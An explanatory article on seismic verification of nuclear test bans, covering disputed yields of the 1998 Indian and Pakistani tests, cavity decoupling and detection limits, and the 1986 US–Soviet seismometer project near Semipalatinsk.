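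The uncertainty is much larger at an unfamiliar site. From explosions under very different conditions, Khalturin and colleagues worked out the largest magnitude that a given yield can produce in hard rock:

largest magnitude = 4.64 + 0.73 log Y

By this formula, an explosion of mb 6.1 in hard rock must have a yield of at least about 100 kilotons. The Nevada formula gives about 490 kilotons for the same magnitude, and dry or porous rock would allow an even larger yield. Yields below 10 kilotons are also harder to estimate because small explosions do not always transfer their energy efficiently to the surrounding rock. The sites of the 1998 Indian and Pakistani tests were far less well calibrated than Nevada or Semipalatinsk.

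## The Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998

In May 1998 India and Pakistan announced eleven nuclear explosions in less than three weeks. Neither country had signed the CTBT, and both wanted the world to know about their tests. Seismologists suspected them of testing smaller bombs than they claimed, whereas the United States had earlier accused the Soviet Union of testing larger ones than it admitted.

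### Claims and estimates

India announced that it had fired three devices simultaneously on 11 May at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. It said the largest was a 43-kiloton thermonuclear device, or hydrogen bomb, in which a first nuclear explosion sets off a second stage that releases energy by fusion. The others were a 12-kiloton fission bomb and a 0.2-kiloton device. India announced two more small explosions on 13 May. Pakistan followed with five on 28 May and a sixth on 30 May.

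In September, Brian Barker and 18 co-authors disputed the yields in *Science*, and Terry Wallace of the University of Arizona disputed them in a seismology journal. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC), which designed India's thermonuclear device, quoted and answered both papers in a newsletter article by Sikka, Roy and colleagues (1998), *Update on the yield of May 11-13, 1998 Nuclear Detonations at Pokhran*. Wallace also co-wrote *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* with van der Vink, Park and colleagues (1998). The table includes further figures from Barker and Wallace that appeared in Sublette (2001), *What Are the Real Yields of India's Test?*, the Indian magazine Frontline and the Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan, India Nuclear Claims Called Inflated*.

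| Date | Devices announced | Yield claimed (kilotons) | Recorded mb | Outside estimates (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May, India | 3 | 43 + 12 + 0.2 | 5.0 (IDC), 5.2 (US Geological Survey) | Barker: 9–16. Wallace: 10–15. Van der Vink and colleagues: 12, range 5–25 |
| 13 May, India | 2 | 0.5 + 0.3 | No signal | Barker: at most 0.03, or 0.3 in loose sand. Wallace: at most 0.10–0.15 |
| 28 May, Pakistan | 5 | 40–45 in total | 4.6 (IDC) | Wallace: 9–12. Van der Vink and colleagues: about 10 |
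| 30 May, Pakistan | 1 | 15–18 | 4.3 (IDC) | Wallace: 4–6. Van der Vink and colleagues: about 5 |

The three estimates for 11 May agree well, but Wallace was an author of all three. Scientists at the US weapons laboratories initially put the total at 15 to 25 kilotons, according to Physics Today (1998). That is higher than the three estimates but still less than half of India's figure of 55 kilotons.

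### One magnitude, two yields

Nobody disputed that 11 May was an explosion. The IDC used records from 62 stations. At Nilore in Pakistan, about 740 km from the test site, the P waves were large relative to the S waves at high frequencies, as they should be for an explosion. Walter, Rodgers and colleagues (2005), in *The May 18, 1998 Indian Nuclear Test Seismograms at station NIL*, established this by comparing the record with that of a nearby earthquake. (The title misdates the test.)

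The yield was harder to determine. With an mb of 5.2, the formulas for Semipalatinsk and Nevada give:

Semipalatinsk: log Y = (5.2 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 1.00, so Y is 10 kilotons

Nevada: log Y = (5.2 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 1.58, so Y is about 38 kilotons

Wallace chose the Semipalatinsk constants, and Barker's team also treated Pokhran and Semipalatinsk as similar. Both did so mainly because earthquake records show that the Pokhran region transmits seismic waves well, which makes Nevada a poor model for it. But no one had calibrated the site with an explosion of independently known yield, so van der Vink and colleagues gave a wide range of 5 to 25 kilotons.

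Even the Nevada formula gives a yield well below 55 kilotons. BARC reached 58 kilotons by making two corrections, one to the magnitude and one to the formula. The table shows the yield in kilotons with and without each correction.

| Formula | mb 5.2, as published | mb 5.39, after BARC's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Semipalatinsk | 10 | 18 |
| BARC's for Pokhran (mb = 4.05 + 0.77 log Y) | 31 | 55 |
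| Nevada | 38 | 65 |

BARC's claim therefore needs both corrections. If seismologists accept the higher magnitude but keep the Semipalatinsk constants, they get only 18 kilotons.

### Did the explosions interfere?

The two large devices were in shafts about a kilometre apart, on a line running east to west. Waves from both would reach stations to the north and south together and reinforce each other, but at stations to the east and west one set would arrive slightly late and partly cancel the other. BARC argued that this interference had lowered the worldwide average magnitude by about 0.2 units.

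The delay looks too short to explain BARC's correction, which implies that the waves lost about a third of their combined height. Waves on their way to distant stations sweep across the ground at 14 km per second or more, so a separation of one kilometre delays them by 0.07 seconds at most. Two equal waves with a period of one second, out of step by that much, still add up to 98% of their full height.

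Sublette, who reviews the whole dispute on the Nuclear Weapon Archive website, did find a pattern that favours BARC. It comes from a 2001 study by British seismologists at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, who compared the 1998 explosion with India's first test, in 1974, at 12 stations that had recorded both. At the four stations closest to due north, the 1998 explosion was on average 0.55 units larger than the 1974 one. At the other eight, the difference was only about 0.33. Wallace had found no such pattern in the Geological Survey's data, but BARC pointed out that about 70 of the Survey's stations lay in one narrow band of directions. The difference may well have depended on direction, though a delay of 0.07 seconds doesn't readily explain why.

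### The rock at Pokhran and the test of 1974

BARC's other correction has a better physical basis. The Semipalatinsk constants describe explosions in hard rock below the water table, whereas India's 1974 test was in dry sandstone and shale, which transmit less of the shock. The British team complained that India had not released the depth, the type of rock or its water content for the 1998 tests, all of which would have helped outsiders estimate the yield. *Body-wave magnitude bias between Pokhran and eastern Kazakh nuclear test sites* (Sikka, Roy and Basu, 2002) puts the difference between the sites at about 0.4 magnitude units.

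The weakness is that BARC chose its constant of 4.05 to make the formula give the official yield of 12 to 13 kilotons for the 1974 explosion, which had an mb of 4.9. If the official yield was too high, so is every estimate based on that constant.

The stated yield of 13 kilotons for the 1974 test was probably too high. Homi Sethna, who headed India's Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, said in 1996 that the yield had been much lower than stated. P. K. Iyengar, second-in-command of the 1974 project and later the commission's chairman, put it at 8 to 10 kilotons. If it was 8 kilotons, BARC's method gives a constant of 4.2 and, for an mb of 5.2, a yield of about 20 kilotons for the 1998 explosion.

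The crater from 1974 also suggests a yield of about 8 kilotons. Wallace had used it to argue for less than 5, assuming that the ground had simply collapsed into the cavity. BARC objected that this was not an ordinary collapse, because the crater's radius was 47 metres and the cavity's only 30. Sublette agrees with BARC. He based the 8-kiloton estimate on a comparison with the craters of two American tests that had been just deep enough, or not quite deep enough, to avoid throwing out rock. A yield of 13 kilotons would have required the soft rock at Pokhran to contain the blast better than granite does.

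Comparing the 1998 Indian test directly with the 1974 one avoids many of the uncertainties about the site, but it gives only a ratio, which must be multiplied by the 1974 yield. The British team found an average difference of 0.37 magnitude units, which means that the 1998 explosion was about 3.1 times as large. This gives 40 kilotons if the 1974 yield was 13, and 25 if it was 8. An early comparison at one Canadian array had suggested a ratio of about two. BARC calculated a ratio of 4.45 from a difference of 0.5 units. However, the differences in its table average slightly less than 0.5, even after correction for interference.

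BARC's best comparison used Lg waves, the crustal waves that had worked well for Soviet tests. Roy, Nair and colleagues (1999), in *Indian explosions of 11 May 1998*, found that these waves were 3.7 times as large in 1998 as in 1974 at the Gauribidanur array in southern India, and converted this to a yield ratio of 4.83. If the 1974 test yielded 8 kilotons, that ratio gives 39 kilotons for 1998, well above most outside estimates but well below 55.

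### Surface waves and radiochemistry

BARC also had evidence that did not depend on the 1974 test. Its average surface-wave magnitude (Ms) of 3.62 gives a yield of 58 kilotons in a standard formula, Ms = 2.14 + 0.84 log Y, where Y is the yield in kilotons. *Discrimination of Explosions and Earthquakes* (Baruah, Kumar and Kumar, 2016) applies the same formula to the Nilore record and gets about 50 kilotons. It also notes that the British team had measured an Ms of only 3.2 at Nilore, which would mean about 18 kilotons.

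The surface waves recorded at Nilore are a poor guide because they were inverted, like those of some Soviet tests. Walter and colleagues think these waves came mostly from released strain, equivalent to an earthquake of about magnitude 4.

The radiochemical evidence came from two boreholes, one at the centre of the thermonuclear explosion and the other 32 metres away. BARC measured the radioactive products at different depths in each hole, assumed that they were spread evenly out to 40 metres, and calculated a yield of 50 kilotons, give or take 10. But the boreholes show only that the products reached 32 metres. Sublette recalculated with that radius and got 32 kilotons, because the calculated yield depends on the square of the radius. He also estimates that a cavity of at least 32 metres would require at least 22 kilotons if the device was 250 metres down. The depth is uncertain, but if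 he is right, the lowest seismic estimates are too low.

A more accurate radiochemical method compares the products of fission with the nuclear material left over in the same sample, so nobody has to guess how far the debris spread. India has not published these measurements, which would reveal details of the weapon's design.

None of this evidence establishes the precise yield of the 11 May explosions. The official figure is right only if the 1974 test was as large as India said and the interference was much stronger than the geometry suggests, and both are doubtful. Estimates near 10 kilotons depend just as heavily on the assumption that Pokhran resembles Semipalatinsk. Baruah and colleagues also cite a 2005 Chinese study that estimated about 36 kilotons.

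### The silent tests of 13 May

No station outside India found a signal from the two explosions of 13 May. Their announced yields added up to 0.8 kilotons, and the CTBT's network was designed to detect about 1 kiloton anywhere in the world. Opponents of the treaty in the United States still took the lack of a signal as proof that a country could test undetected.

Seismologists could still calculate how large an explosion the noise might have hidden. NORSAR's *Monitoring of the Indian underground nuclear tests of May 1998* (1998) used the explosion of 11 May to calibrate eleven stations for the site. At the announced time, 06:51 GMT, the upper limit on a hidden explosion was mb 2.4, with 90% confidence. Without Nilore, the one station at regional distance, it was 2.9. Nilore therefore lowered the limit by half a magnitude unit, a factor of more than four in yield. Adding the ten distant stations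 to Nilore did not lower it further.

BARC's own formula converts mb 2.4 to a yield of about 7 tons, although nobody had fitted these formulas to such small explosions. India later said it had fired one of the devices in a sand dune, and loose sand transmits shock poorly. Even with a generous allowance for this, van der Vink and colleagues thought that no more than 100 tons could have escaped detection.

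BARC replied that outsiders had set their limits too low because they underestimated the explosion of 11 May. This objection has some force, because Barker's team had calculated the yield of 13 May relative to that of 11 May, as at least 500 times smaller. If the earlier yield was 55 kilotons, the limit for 13 May becomes 110 tons, and sand would have to weaken the signal by a further factor of seven to hide the 800 tons India claimed. Barker's paper allowed for a factor of ten in sand. India's claim for 13 May is therefore possible only if its claim for 11 May is also right and the sand strongly muffled both of the 13 May explosions.

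The lack of a detected seismic signal doesn't show that nothing happened. India released a photograph of a small crater in a dune, and *Fission Signatures of Tests on Sub-Kiloton Devices* (Attarde, Shukla and colleagues, 1999) reported radiation measurements from boreholes at the sites. These measurements also come from BARC, and outsiders have not been able to take their own samples.

### Pakistan's tests

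The University of California, San Diego, had installed the Nilore station for research and ran it with Pakistan's nuclear centre. Anyone could download its data almost immediately, but the data stopped two hours before Pakistan's first test.

This did little to hide the tests. The IDC used records from 65 stations for the 28 May test and 51 for the 30 May test. A network in Kyrgyzstan measured a magnitude of 4.8 for the first test, according to UC San Diego's *1998 Pakistan underground nuclear tests*, but aftershocks of a large Afghan earthquake obscured the second test there.

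The outside estimates already included a large allowance for the site. For mb 4.6, the Semipalatinsk formula gives less than 2 kilotons and the Nevada formula about 7, both below the 10 kilotons that van der Vink and colleagues suggested. A 40-kiloton explosion would register as 4.6 only if the site produced signals about 0.6 units weaker than Nevada's. With the Kyrgyz figure of 4.8, the difference would still be 0.4. The evidence against Pakistan's figures is strong, although its site was as uncalibrated as India's.

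### How many devices, and of what type?

Explosions that go off together at one site merge into a single seismic signal. If India set off three on 11 May, the record shows that they were close together and went off within a fraction of a second, but it cannot confirm that there were three. A 0.2-kiloton explosion would have been lost in the signal from the other two. Physics World's *India and Pakistan lied about nuclear tests* (1998) reported that India had detonated three devices, not five. This figure seems to be India's own count for 11 May, without the two of 13 May, since the seismograms provide no count. For 28 May, Pakistani sources variously reported two, three and five explosions, according to Tucson Weekly's *Nuke Duds?*, and seismologists could not say which number was right.

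Seismograms do not show the type of device either. BARC pointed out that the United States had tested a thermonuclear device with a yield of only 2.3 kilotons, so a low yield does not rule out a hydrogen bomb. A low yield would matter only if the designers had expected a much higher one, because the shortfall would then suggest that the fusion stage had not worked properly.

In August 2009 K. Santhanam, a retired Indian defence scientist, said that the fusion stage of India's thermonuclear device had not worked as intended. He and Ashok Parthasarathi then wrote in The Hindu's *Pokhran-II thermonuclear test, a failure* (2009) that it had "actually failed". Santhanam concluded that India should not sign the CTBT because it might need to test again. His claim carried weight because he had worked in the weapons establishment, but Arms Control Association's *India's NSA* noted that he at first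 cited only unspecified seismic measurements and the opinions of foreign experts.

Iyengar had a more moderate view. Mainstream Weekly reported that he had no reason to dispute a yield above 40 kilotons, but that he thought the fusion fuel had burned inefficiently and he too wanted more tests.

The Indian government rejected Santhanam's account. A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, who had led the defence research organisation in 1998, maintained that the tests had succeeded. R. Chidambaram, the government's principal scientific adviser and a co-author of several BARC papers on the yields, said that the critics were obliged to produce scientific evidence. The most useful evidence would be the composition of the bomb debris, which the government has kept secret.

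## Muffled explosions and the smallest test that can be seen

Unlike India and Pakistan in 1998, a state that broke a test ban in secret would try to weaken the seismic signal from its tests, so monitors have to estimate how much it could do so and how much of the signal would still reach their stations.

### An explosion in a cavity

The main concern is decoupling, which means weakening an explosion's seismic waves by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Albert Latter first proposed the idea in 1959. In a large enough cavity, most of the energy raises the pressure of the gas instead of crushing and melting rock. The pressure can reach 100 times atmospheric pressure, according to the US National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). The gas presses on the walls much less violently than a shock in solid rock would, so the walls give slightly and spring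 back without breaking.

The decoupling factor is how many times smaller the seismic waves are when an explosion is set off in a cavity than when the same explosion is packed in rock. A factor of 70 lowers the magnitude by log 70, or 1.85 units. Seismologists call an explosion fully decoupled when the cavity is large enough for its walls to spring back completely. The explosion still sends out seismic waves, but a larger cavity would not weaken them further.

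Latter's idea undermined the Geneva plan of 1958, whose designers had assumed that testers would not muffle their explosions. It also weakened any limit stated as a magnitude. Under the limit of 4.75 that the United States proposed in 1960, a tester could legally have set off much larger explosions by muffling them. Neither side could prove how well the method would work, because nobody had tried it with a nuclear explosion. For the next 50 years, critics of a ban cited decoupling as one of the main obstacles to verifying it.

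### Salmon and Sterling

The United States tried the method in a salt dome near Hattiesburg, Mississippi. On 22 October 1964 it set off Salmon, a 5.3-kiloton device packed in the salt 830 metres down. Stations on the East Coast recorded waves four to six times stronger than expected, according to the Nuclear Museum. The explosion left a roughly spherical cavity with a radius of about 17 metres.

On 3 December 1966 the United States set off Sterling, a 380-tonne nuclear explosion, inside that cavity. The plan also included a chemical explosion of about 2 tonnes in a nearby drill hole for comparison, according to *Seismic measurements of explosions in the Tatum Salt Dome, Mississippi*. Sterling's waves were about 72 times smaller (plus or minus 8) than those of an ordinary explosion of the same yield, so they looked like the waves from a little over 5 tonnes. A calculation just before the test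 had predicted a factor of about 125.

The first analysis suggested that the explosion had been much too powerful for its cavity, and that a larger cavity might have muffled it better. *Sterling revisited* found that this analysis was mistaken because it had not properly allowed for noise in the records. Denny and Goodman (1990), in *A case study of the seismic source function*, also re-examined the data and found that Sterling had been almost fully decoupled. They concluded that a larger cavity would not have raised the decoupling factor much above 70.

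People have often applied this factor, which was measured in the 380-tonne Sterling explosion in salt, to much larger explosions, claiming for example that a 70-kiloton test could look like a 1-kiloton one. The National Research Council rejects this claim because a 70-kiloton explosion cannot be fully decoupled.

### The Soviet test at Azgir

The best evidence about larger explosions comes from Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. In 1971 the Soviet Union set off a 64-kiloton explosion in a salt dome there, which left a large cavity. On 29 March 1976 it set off one of 8 to 10 kilotons inside the cavity, over 20 times Sterling's yield. The cavity was too small to fully decouple an explosion of that size.

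The 1971 explosion had a magnitude of 6.06 and the 1976 explosion 4.06, so the second produced waves with a hundredth of the amplitude. If amplitude is proportional to yield, the lower yield reduced the waves by a factor of six to eight, and the cavity reduced them by a further factor of 12 to 15. With the slope of 0.75 that fits large tests at Semipalatinsk, the cavity's factor would be 21 to 25, still far below Sterling's 72. Computer models adjusted to match Sterling had given a factor of 50 to 65 for Azgir, so a tester relying on them would have expected a much smaller signal than the real one.

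The National Research Council reports that many stations in Europe and Asia recorded the 1976 explosion, as did stations as far away as Canada. It adds that news reports at the time identified the explosion as a decoupled nuclear test. But Kitov writes that decoupling hid it from observers outside the Soviet Union. The council's account is more convincing because it gives a magnitude and decoupling factors measured at stations up to 2,760 km away.

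### Tunnels, hard rock and the 2026 experiment

Nobody is known to have set off a nuclear explosion in a large cavity in hard rock, which is far more common than thick salt. Chemical explosions in hard rock, from a few pounds to about 10 tonnes, have produced decoupling factors of about 20 to 40. In long, tunnel-like cavities the factors were only about 5 to 10, according to a 1997 study that Kitov co-wrote. It is unclear how well these results apply to nuclear explosions, which release their energy from a much smaller mass.

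Muffling also works less well at high frequencies. In calculations for a fully decoupled 10-kiloton explosion, it weakens low-frequency waves by a factor of about 70, but waves at ten oscillations per second by a factor of only about 15. This is because a muffled explosion has a higher corner frequency, so its waves stay relatively strong at frequencies where those of an ordinary explosion have already weakened. Regional stations often record such high-frequency waves in most of Russia, around the Chinese and Indian test sites, and in North Korea. In north-east China, seismologists have detected chemical explosions of one or two tonnes from about 300 km away.

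On 30 September 2026 the United States set off a chemical explosion in a tunnel at its Nevada site to improve its detection of decoupled tests. The NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, reports that researchers used instruments including seismometers, accelerometers, infrasound sensors (which pick up very low-pitched sound) and electromagnetic sensors. They also used radioactive tracers and collected gas samples. The data will help them check their computer models.

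The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026) reports that the NNSA linked the experiment to its claim that China conducted a decoupled test in June 2020, which China denies. The NNSA's announcement did not give the explosion's size or any results. In 2012, the National Research Council had recommended more decoupling experiments because models had performed badly even in salt. But a chemical explosion cannot settle how a nuclear one would behave in the same cavity.

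### What the 500-tonne figure covers

On 6 February 2026, the CTBTO (2026) said that the treaty's International Monitoring System (IMS) could detect nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. On 17 February, the CTBTO (2026) said that the network could identify events "consistent with nuclear test explosions" at or above that yield. It also reported that the network had recorded two events far below that level on 22 June 2020. So 500 tonnes is roughly the size at which the CTBTO is confident of recognising a possible test, though the network can record smaller explosions.

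The detection threshold itself depends on the region. The National Research Council published these estimates for ordinary explosions in hard rock in geologically stable areas:

| Network and region | Magnitude detected 90% of the time | Equivalent yield | Yield detected only 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMS: Asia, Europe, North Africa, North America | 3.4 | 90 tonnes | about 40 tonnes |
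| IMS: other regions | 3.8 | 200 tonnes | 90 tonnes |
| Areas with good regional networks | 2.8 | 20 tonnes | 6 tonnes |

At Novaya Zemlya, with sensitive arrays nearby, the limit is 5 to 15 tonnes. For geologically active regions, where signals are weaker, the council uses this formula:

mb = 4.05 + log Y

For an mb of 3.8, log Y is −0.25, so Y is about 0.56 kilotons. The CTBTO's figure of 500 tonnes is therefore close to the smallest explosion the network could detect 90% of the time in the worst conditions, though the CTBTO did not say how it calculated the figure.

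A cautious figure also makes sense around Lop Nor. Kitov found that the IDC's reviewed list was incomplete there below a magnitude of about 4.0. In the council's formula for stable regions, that magnitude corresponds to about 350 tonnes, well above the 90 tonnes in the table. An event can produce detectable signals at several stations and still not reach the final list.

These yields are all for explosions packed in rock. A muffled test could have a much larger yield and still look like a packed explosion below 500 tonnes. By the formula for stable regions, the 1976 Azgir test looked like an ordinary explosion of about 400 tonnes, although its true yield was 8 to 10 kilotons. Still, stations on three continents recorded it, and detection has improved greatly since then.

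### The largest test that could be hidden

A monitor may be satisfied with detecting nine tests out of ten, but a tester would probably want no more than a one-in-ten chance of being discovered. For an ordinary explosion, the tester would have to keep the yield to about a third of what the monitor can detect nine times out of ten.

Multiplying the 40 tonnes in the table by a decoupling factor of 70 gives nearly 3 kilotons. The council warns against treating such figures as practical limits. Nobody has achieved a factor of 70 with an explosion as large as a kiloton. Few places have suitable salt domes, and most of those in the former Soviet Union are outside Russia. The council also thinks intelligence services would probably notice the construction work, although outsiders cannot check this judgement.

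It concluded that, with regional stations included, even a fully decoupled test in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to stay below 1 kiloton to keep the chance of detection at or below 10%. It judged concealment plausible only below a few kilotons worldwide, and only up to a few hundred tonnes at well-monitored places. A 2002 National Academies report had put the limit at 1 or 2 kilotons.

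This conclusion is about detecting an event, which is easier than showing that it was an explosion. By the formula for stable regions, a fully decoupled 1-kiloton test would have a magnitude of about 2.6, and earthquakes of that size are very common. The council wanted more work on the smallest events that regional stations can identify. Telling explosions from earthquakes is less of a problem in most areas with thick salt, because earthquakes there are so rare that any event would attract attention.

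The council cites two experts, Turnbull and Leith, who argued that cavities in salt could hide explosions much larger than 1 kiloton by muffling them. Turnbull also claimed that the Soviet Union had concealed two nuclear explosions in mines, but the council replies that seismometers recorded both. The first, in 1972, had a yield of 2.1 kilotons, and 47 open stations recorded it at magnitude 4.6.

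The second case, a 300-tonne explosion in a Ukrainian coal mine in 1979, is less reassuring. The NORSAR array recorded it at magnitude 3.3, but the signal was on file for more than 13 years without leading to a public identification. Seismologists published their analysis only in 1993, after The New York Times had reported the explosion. A modern network would record the event much better, but analysts would still have to recognise it.

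Mine blasts could also hide a nuclear test, but only a small one, because a single large explosion stands out from a mine's sequence of small charges. One study found that the hidden explosion would have to be less than 10% the size of the mine blast. The council puts the practical limit at 10 to 50 tonnes. Mines with frequent large blasts also give analysts many past records to compare with a suspicious blast.

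### What else could give a test away

Radioactive gas can escape even when the seismic signal is tiny. The National Research Council estimated that at least half of all tests near or above 1 kiloton, including those by experienced testers, might release enough xenon to be detected off-site. Leaks are more likely from a decoupled explosion in hard rock, because it does not melt the surrounding rock and cracks stay open. Mill Yard, a small American test in a Nevada cavity in 1985, released radioactive material when workers cleared gas from its tunnel.

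Satellites add another risk for the tester. Radar images taken at different times can reveal small ground movements during construction or after the explosion. Excavated rock and salty waste water can also attract attention.

The more tests a state conducts, the more likely it is that at least one will be detected. If each test has a 90% chance of escaping detection, and the chances are independent, three tests have a 73% chance of all escaping and ten have a 35% chance. Weapons programmes have usually needed several tests to gain confidence in a new design, but a state might need just one, for example to confirm that it had fixed a problem in a warhead or that its first bomb design worked.

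### How useful would a small test be?

According to the National Research Council, Russia and China could use small hidden tests to modernise their arsenals, and Russia might also use them to develop low-yield battlefield weapons. States with less experience could learn some weapons physics or develop crude bombs that threatened their neighbours, even if this hardly changed the balance between the United States and Russia.

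The council replied mainly that a country would probably need several tests of more than a kiloton each to develop a strategic weapon outside the range of designs it has already tested. Monitors would probably detect those tests even if the country tried to conceal them. The council also argued that a state with enough nuclear material can build a simple fission bomb without testing, so a test ban cannot prevent that threat. It thought none of the gains from small tests would force the United States to resume testing.

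Remote monitoring cannot detect the smallest experiments. A hydronuclear test releases a tiny amount of nuclear energy, and a strong steel vessel can contain it. American laboratories ran 46 of these tests during the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961, mostly to study the safety of existing weapons. President Eisenhower ruled that they were not weapon tests. The Soviet Union ran about 90 up to 1990. Russia has historically used the term "hydronuclear" for yields of up to 100 kg of TNT, whereas the United States set the limit at 2 kg.

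The State Department maintains that the CTBT bans nuclear explosions of any yield. The council found no significant advantage for a state in testing below 1 tonne, but it acknowledged that seismic stations could not show whether such tests were happening. It suggested that states could ease suspicions about these tests by agreeing to give each other more access to their test sites.

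## The 1986 agreement to place American seismometers near Semipalatinsk

Seismic stations close to a test site can detect much smaller explosions than distant ones, but Americans could not set one up near a Soviet test site until 1986, 23 years after the test-ban talks ended in January 1963. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private environmental group founded by lawyers around 1970, got permission to do so, though it had no seismologists of its own.

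### A moratorium and an offer

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985 and stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August, the 40th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He planned to pause until the end of the year but extended the moratorium through 1986, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), written by three physicists who took part in these events. Gorbachev wanted the United States to stop testing too, but the Reagan administration refused and said that nobody could verify a moratorium.

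The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, was one of Gorbachev's advisers and part of what von Hippel (2013) calls his "brain trust". At a conference in Copenhagen in October 1985, Velikhov told von Hippel that the Soviet Union would let a foreign group put seismometers around Semipalatinsk. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) calls this an astonishing reversal of Soviet secrecy. It adds that Thomas Cochran, a physicist at NRDC, was already arguing for a joint project, but NRDC did not put its plan to the academy until May 1986.

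### From a lunch in Washington to a signature in Moscow

Cochran had been trying to work out how many tests the United States had kept secret. He realised that seismometers outside the Nevada test site could detect even the small ones. But he expected nobody to fund a project that exposed only American tests, because it would look like a favour to Moscow. He told Hughes (2026), in *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran*, that a colleague suggested monitoring tests in both the United States and the Soviet Union.

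In January 1986 Cochran drafted identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev and showed them to Vitaly Churkin, a young Soviet diplomat, over lunch in Washington. Churkin insisted that the letters also call on the United States to join the moratorium, which ended that attempt. Cochran then turned to scientists, presenting the plan to a Soviet delegation at a meeting in Virginia and discussing it with von Hippel, who was about to visit Moscow. After talking to von Hippel there, Velikhov agreed to hold a workshop on verifying a test ban.

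Before the workshop, Cochran and Adrian DeWind, the lawyer who chaired NRDC, briefed the State Department. The deputy secretary, John Whitehead, replied with a short letter asking them to keep US policies in mind. He neither endorsed nor opposed the project, and they took this as permission to go.

Cochran presented the plan in Moscow on 22 May 1986. On the afternoon of 28 May, he and DeWind drafted an agreement with Velikhov's staff, and DeWind and Velikhov signed it that evening.

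Accounts differ on whether Velikhov had permission to sign. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute* (1997), he said he had already spoken to Gorbachev and Marshal Akhromeyev, chief of the general staff, and had their permission. In *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987), Cochran said the Soviet government had approved the basic idea by 28 May. In 2026, Cochran said Velikhov never got all the permissions he needed. Gorbachev may have agreed informally, but the written approval came six weeks after the signing.

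### The decision of 9 July

The American team arrived in Moscow in early July with 20 tons of equipment. Velikhov was in hospital, and officials told the team that it could not go to Kazakhstan. The Soviet military strongly opposed the project, according to *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010). So did the ministry responsible for nuclear weapons, according to a Russian history, *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* ("The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests"; Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018).

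Cochran and the Soviet geophysicist Vladimir Keilis-Borok found a compromise. Cochran and Velikhov signed a memorandum stating that recording nuclear weapon tests was "not necessary to the success" of the research. In practice, the Americans would switch off their instruments if the Soviet Union resumed testing. Officials then let the team travel to Karkaralinsk, about 200 km from the test site, where it set up the first station on 9 July.

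On the same day, the Politburo approved the project by issuing *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986) in the name of the party's Central Committee. The resolution accepted a memo of 25 June from six senior officials, including the foreign minister, the defence minister and the head of the nuclear weapons ministry. It put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side and made the academy responsible for receiving the foreigners. The foreign ministry was to tell the United States that the Soviet government supported the project.

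The resolution also ordered the party's propaganda department to promote the project through an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda* and a television report from one of the stations. American critics who called the project propaganda were therefore partly right, but the publicity would not have worked without real stations.

### The stations and who paid for them

By the end of August there were three stations around the test site, at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu. Charles Archambeau of the University of Colorado was the project's chief scientific adviser. Jonathan Berger and James Brune, of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego, led the field teams. Their Soviet partners came from the Institute of Physics of the Earth in Moscow, where Igor Nersesov oversaw the fieldwork.

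The first instruments were portable surface seismometers, mostly on loan from Scripps. The teams used them to measure noise and choose permanent sites. Soviet workers then drilled a hole 70 to 100 metres deep into granite at each site, because there is less noise underground. They also built a vault at the top of each hole and brought in power lines.

*A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes the permanent equipment. A sensor in the borehole measured rapid vibrations, and others in the vault measured slower ones. The system sampled ground motion 250 times a second and recorded frequencies from 100 oscillations per second down to one per hour. Distant monitoring relied mostly on waves of about one oscillation per second, but researchers could use these stations to test whether much faster waves were also useful.

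NRDC raised about $1 million in the first three weeks and obtained an export licence in little more than a week. The main donors were private foundations, including MacArthur, Carnegie and Ploughshares. The permanent instruments and recording equipment cost more than $600,000. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) estimated the project's first-year costs at $2.4 million and called it the largest project NRDC had undertaken.

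### The terms

The agreement was reciprocal, with three stations also planned around the Nevada site, at Deep Springs in California and at Nelson and Troy Canyon in Nevada. This addressed Cochran's worry about appearing one-sided and gave Soviet scientists the same opportunity to study the ground around the American test site.

Soviet and American scientists ran the stations together. Soviet staff were to live at each Kazakh station, while pairs of American seismologists took turns working with them. Neither side therefore had to trust records that the other had made alone. The West had objected to Soviet observatories in 1958 because it would have had to trust such records.

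The data were unclassified, and scientists from both countries could study them and publish their findings. The plan was to send the Kazakh data to a centre at Karkaralinsk and make them available in Moscow, and to send the Nevada data by satellite to San Diego. A computer link between San Diego and Moscow would let the two sides exchange some of the data.

The last condition, switching off the stations during Soviet tests, became important when the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987. A few days before each test, a military official flew to each station, where the crew shut down and sealed the instruments. An official returned the day after the test so the crew could restart them. Restarting often took longer than planned because it was hard to get the American team to every station. By April the stations had been off about half the time since testing resumed.

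Cochran argued that switching off the stations during Soviet tests did not spoil the project, because its main purpose was to show that stations could verify the absence of secret tests. His argument holds for a complete ban, because a government that asked for the stations to be switched off would reveal that it was about to break the ban. The procedure also gave NRDC advance notice of Soviet tests, which no American organisation had received before.

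Under the 150-kiloton limit, however, Soviet tests were legal, and the seismologists lost the records that would have helped most in estimating the yields of those tests. They could still use American tests as indirect evidence, because a P wave loses as much energy going from Nevada to Kazakhstan as it would going the other way. They could compare the P waves recorded at the Kazakh stations with those recorded at well-calibrated stations elsewhere, and work out how much the mantle under Semipalatinsk weakened them. Cochran reported that the first results were consistent with Soviet compliance, but he gave no figures.

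### Fears on both sides

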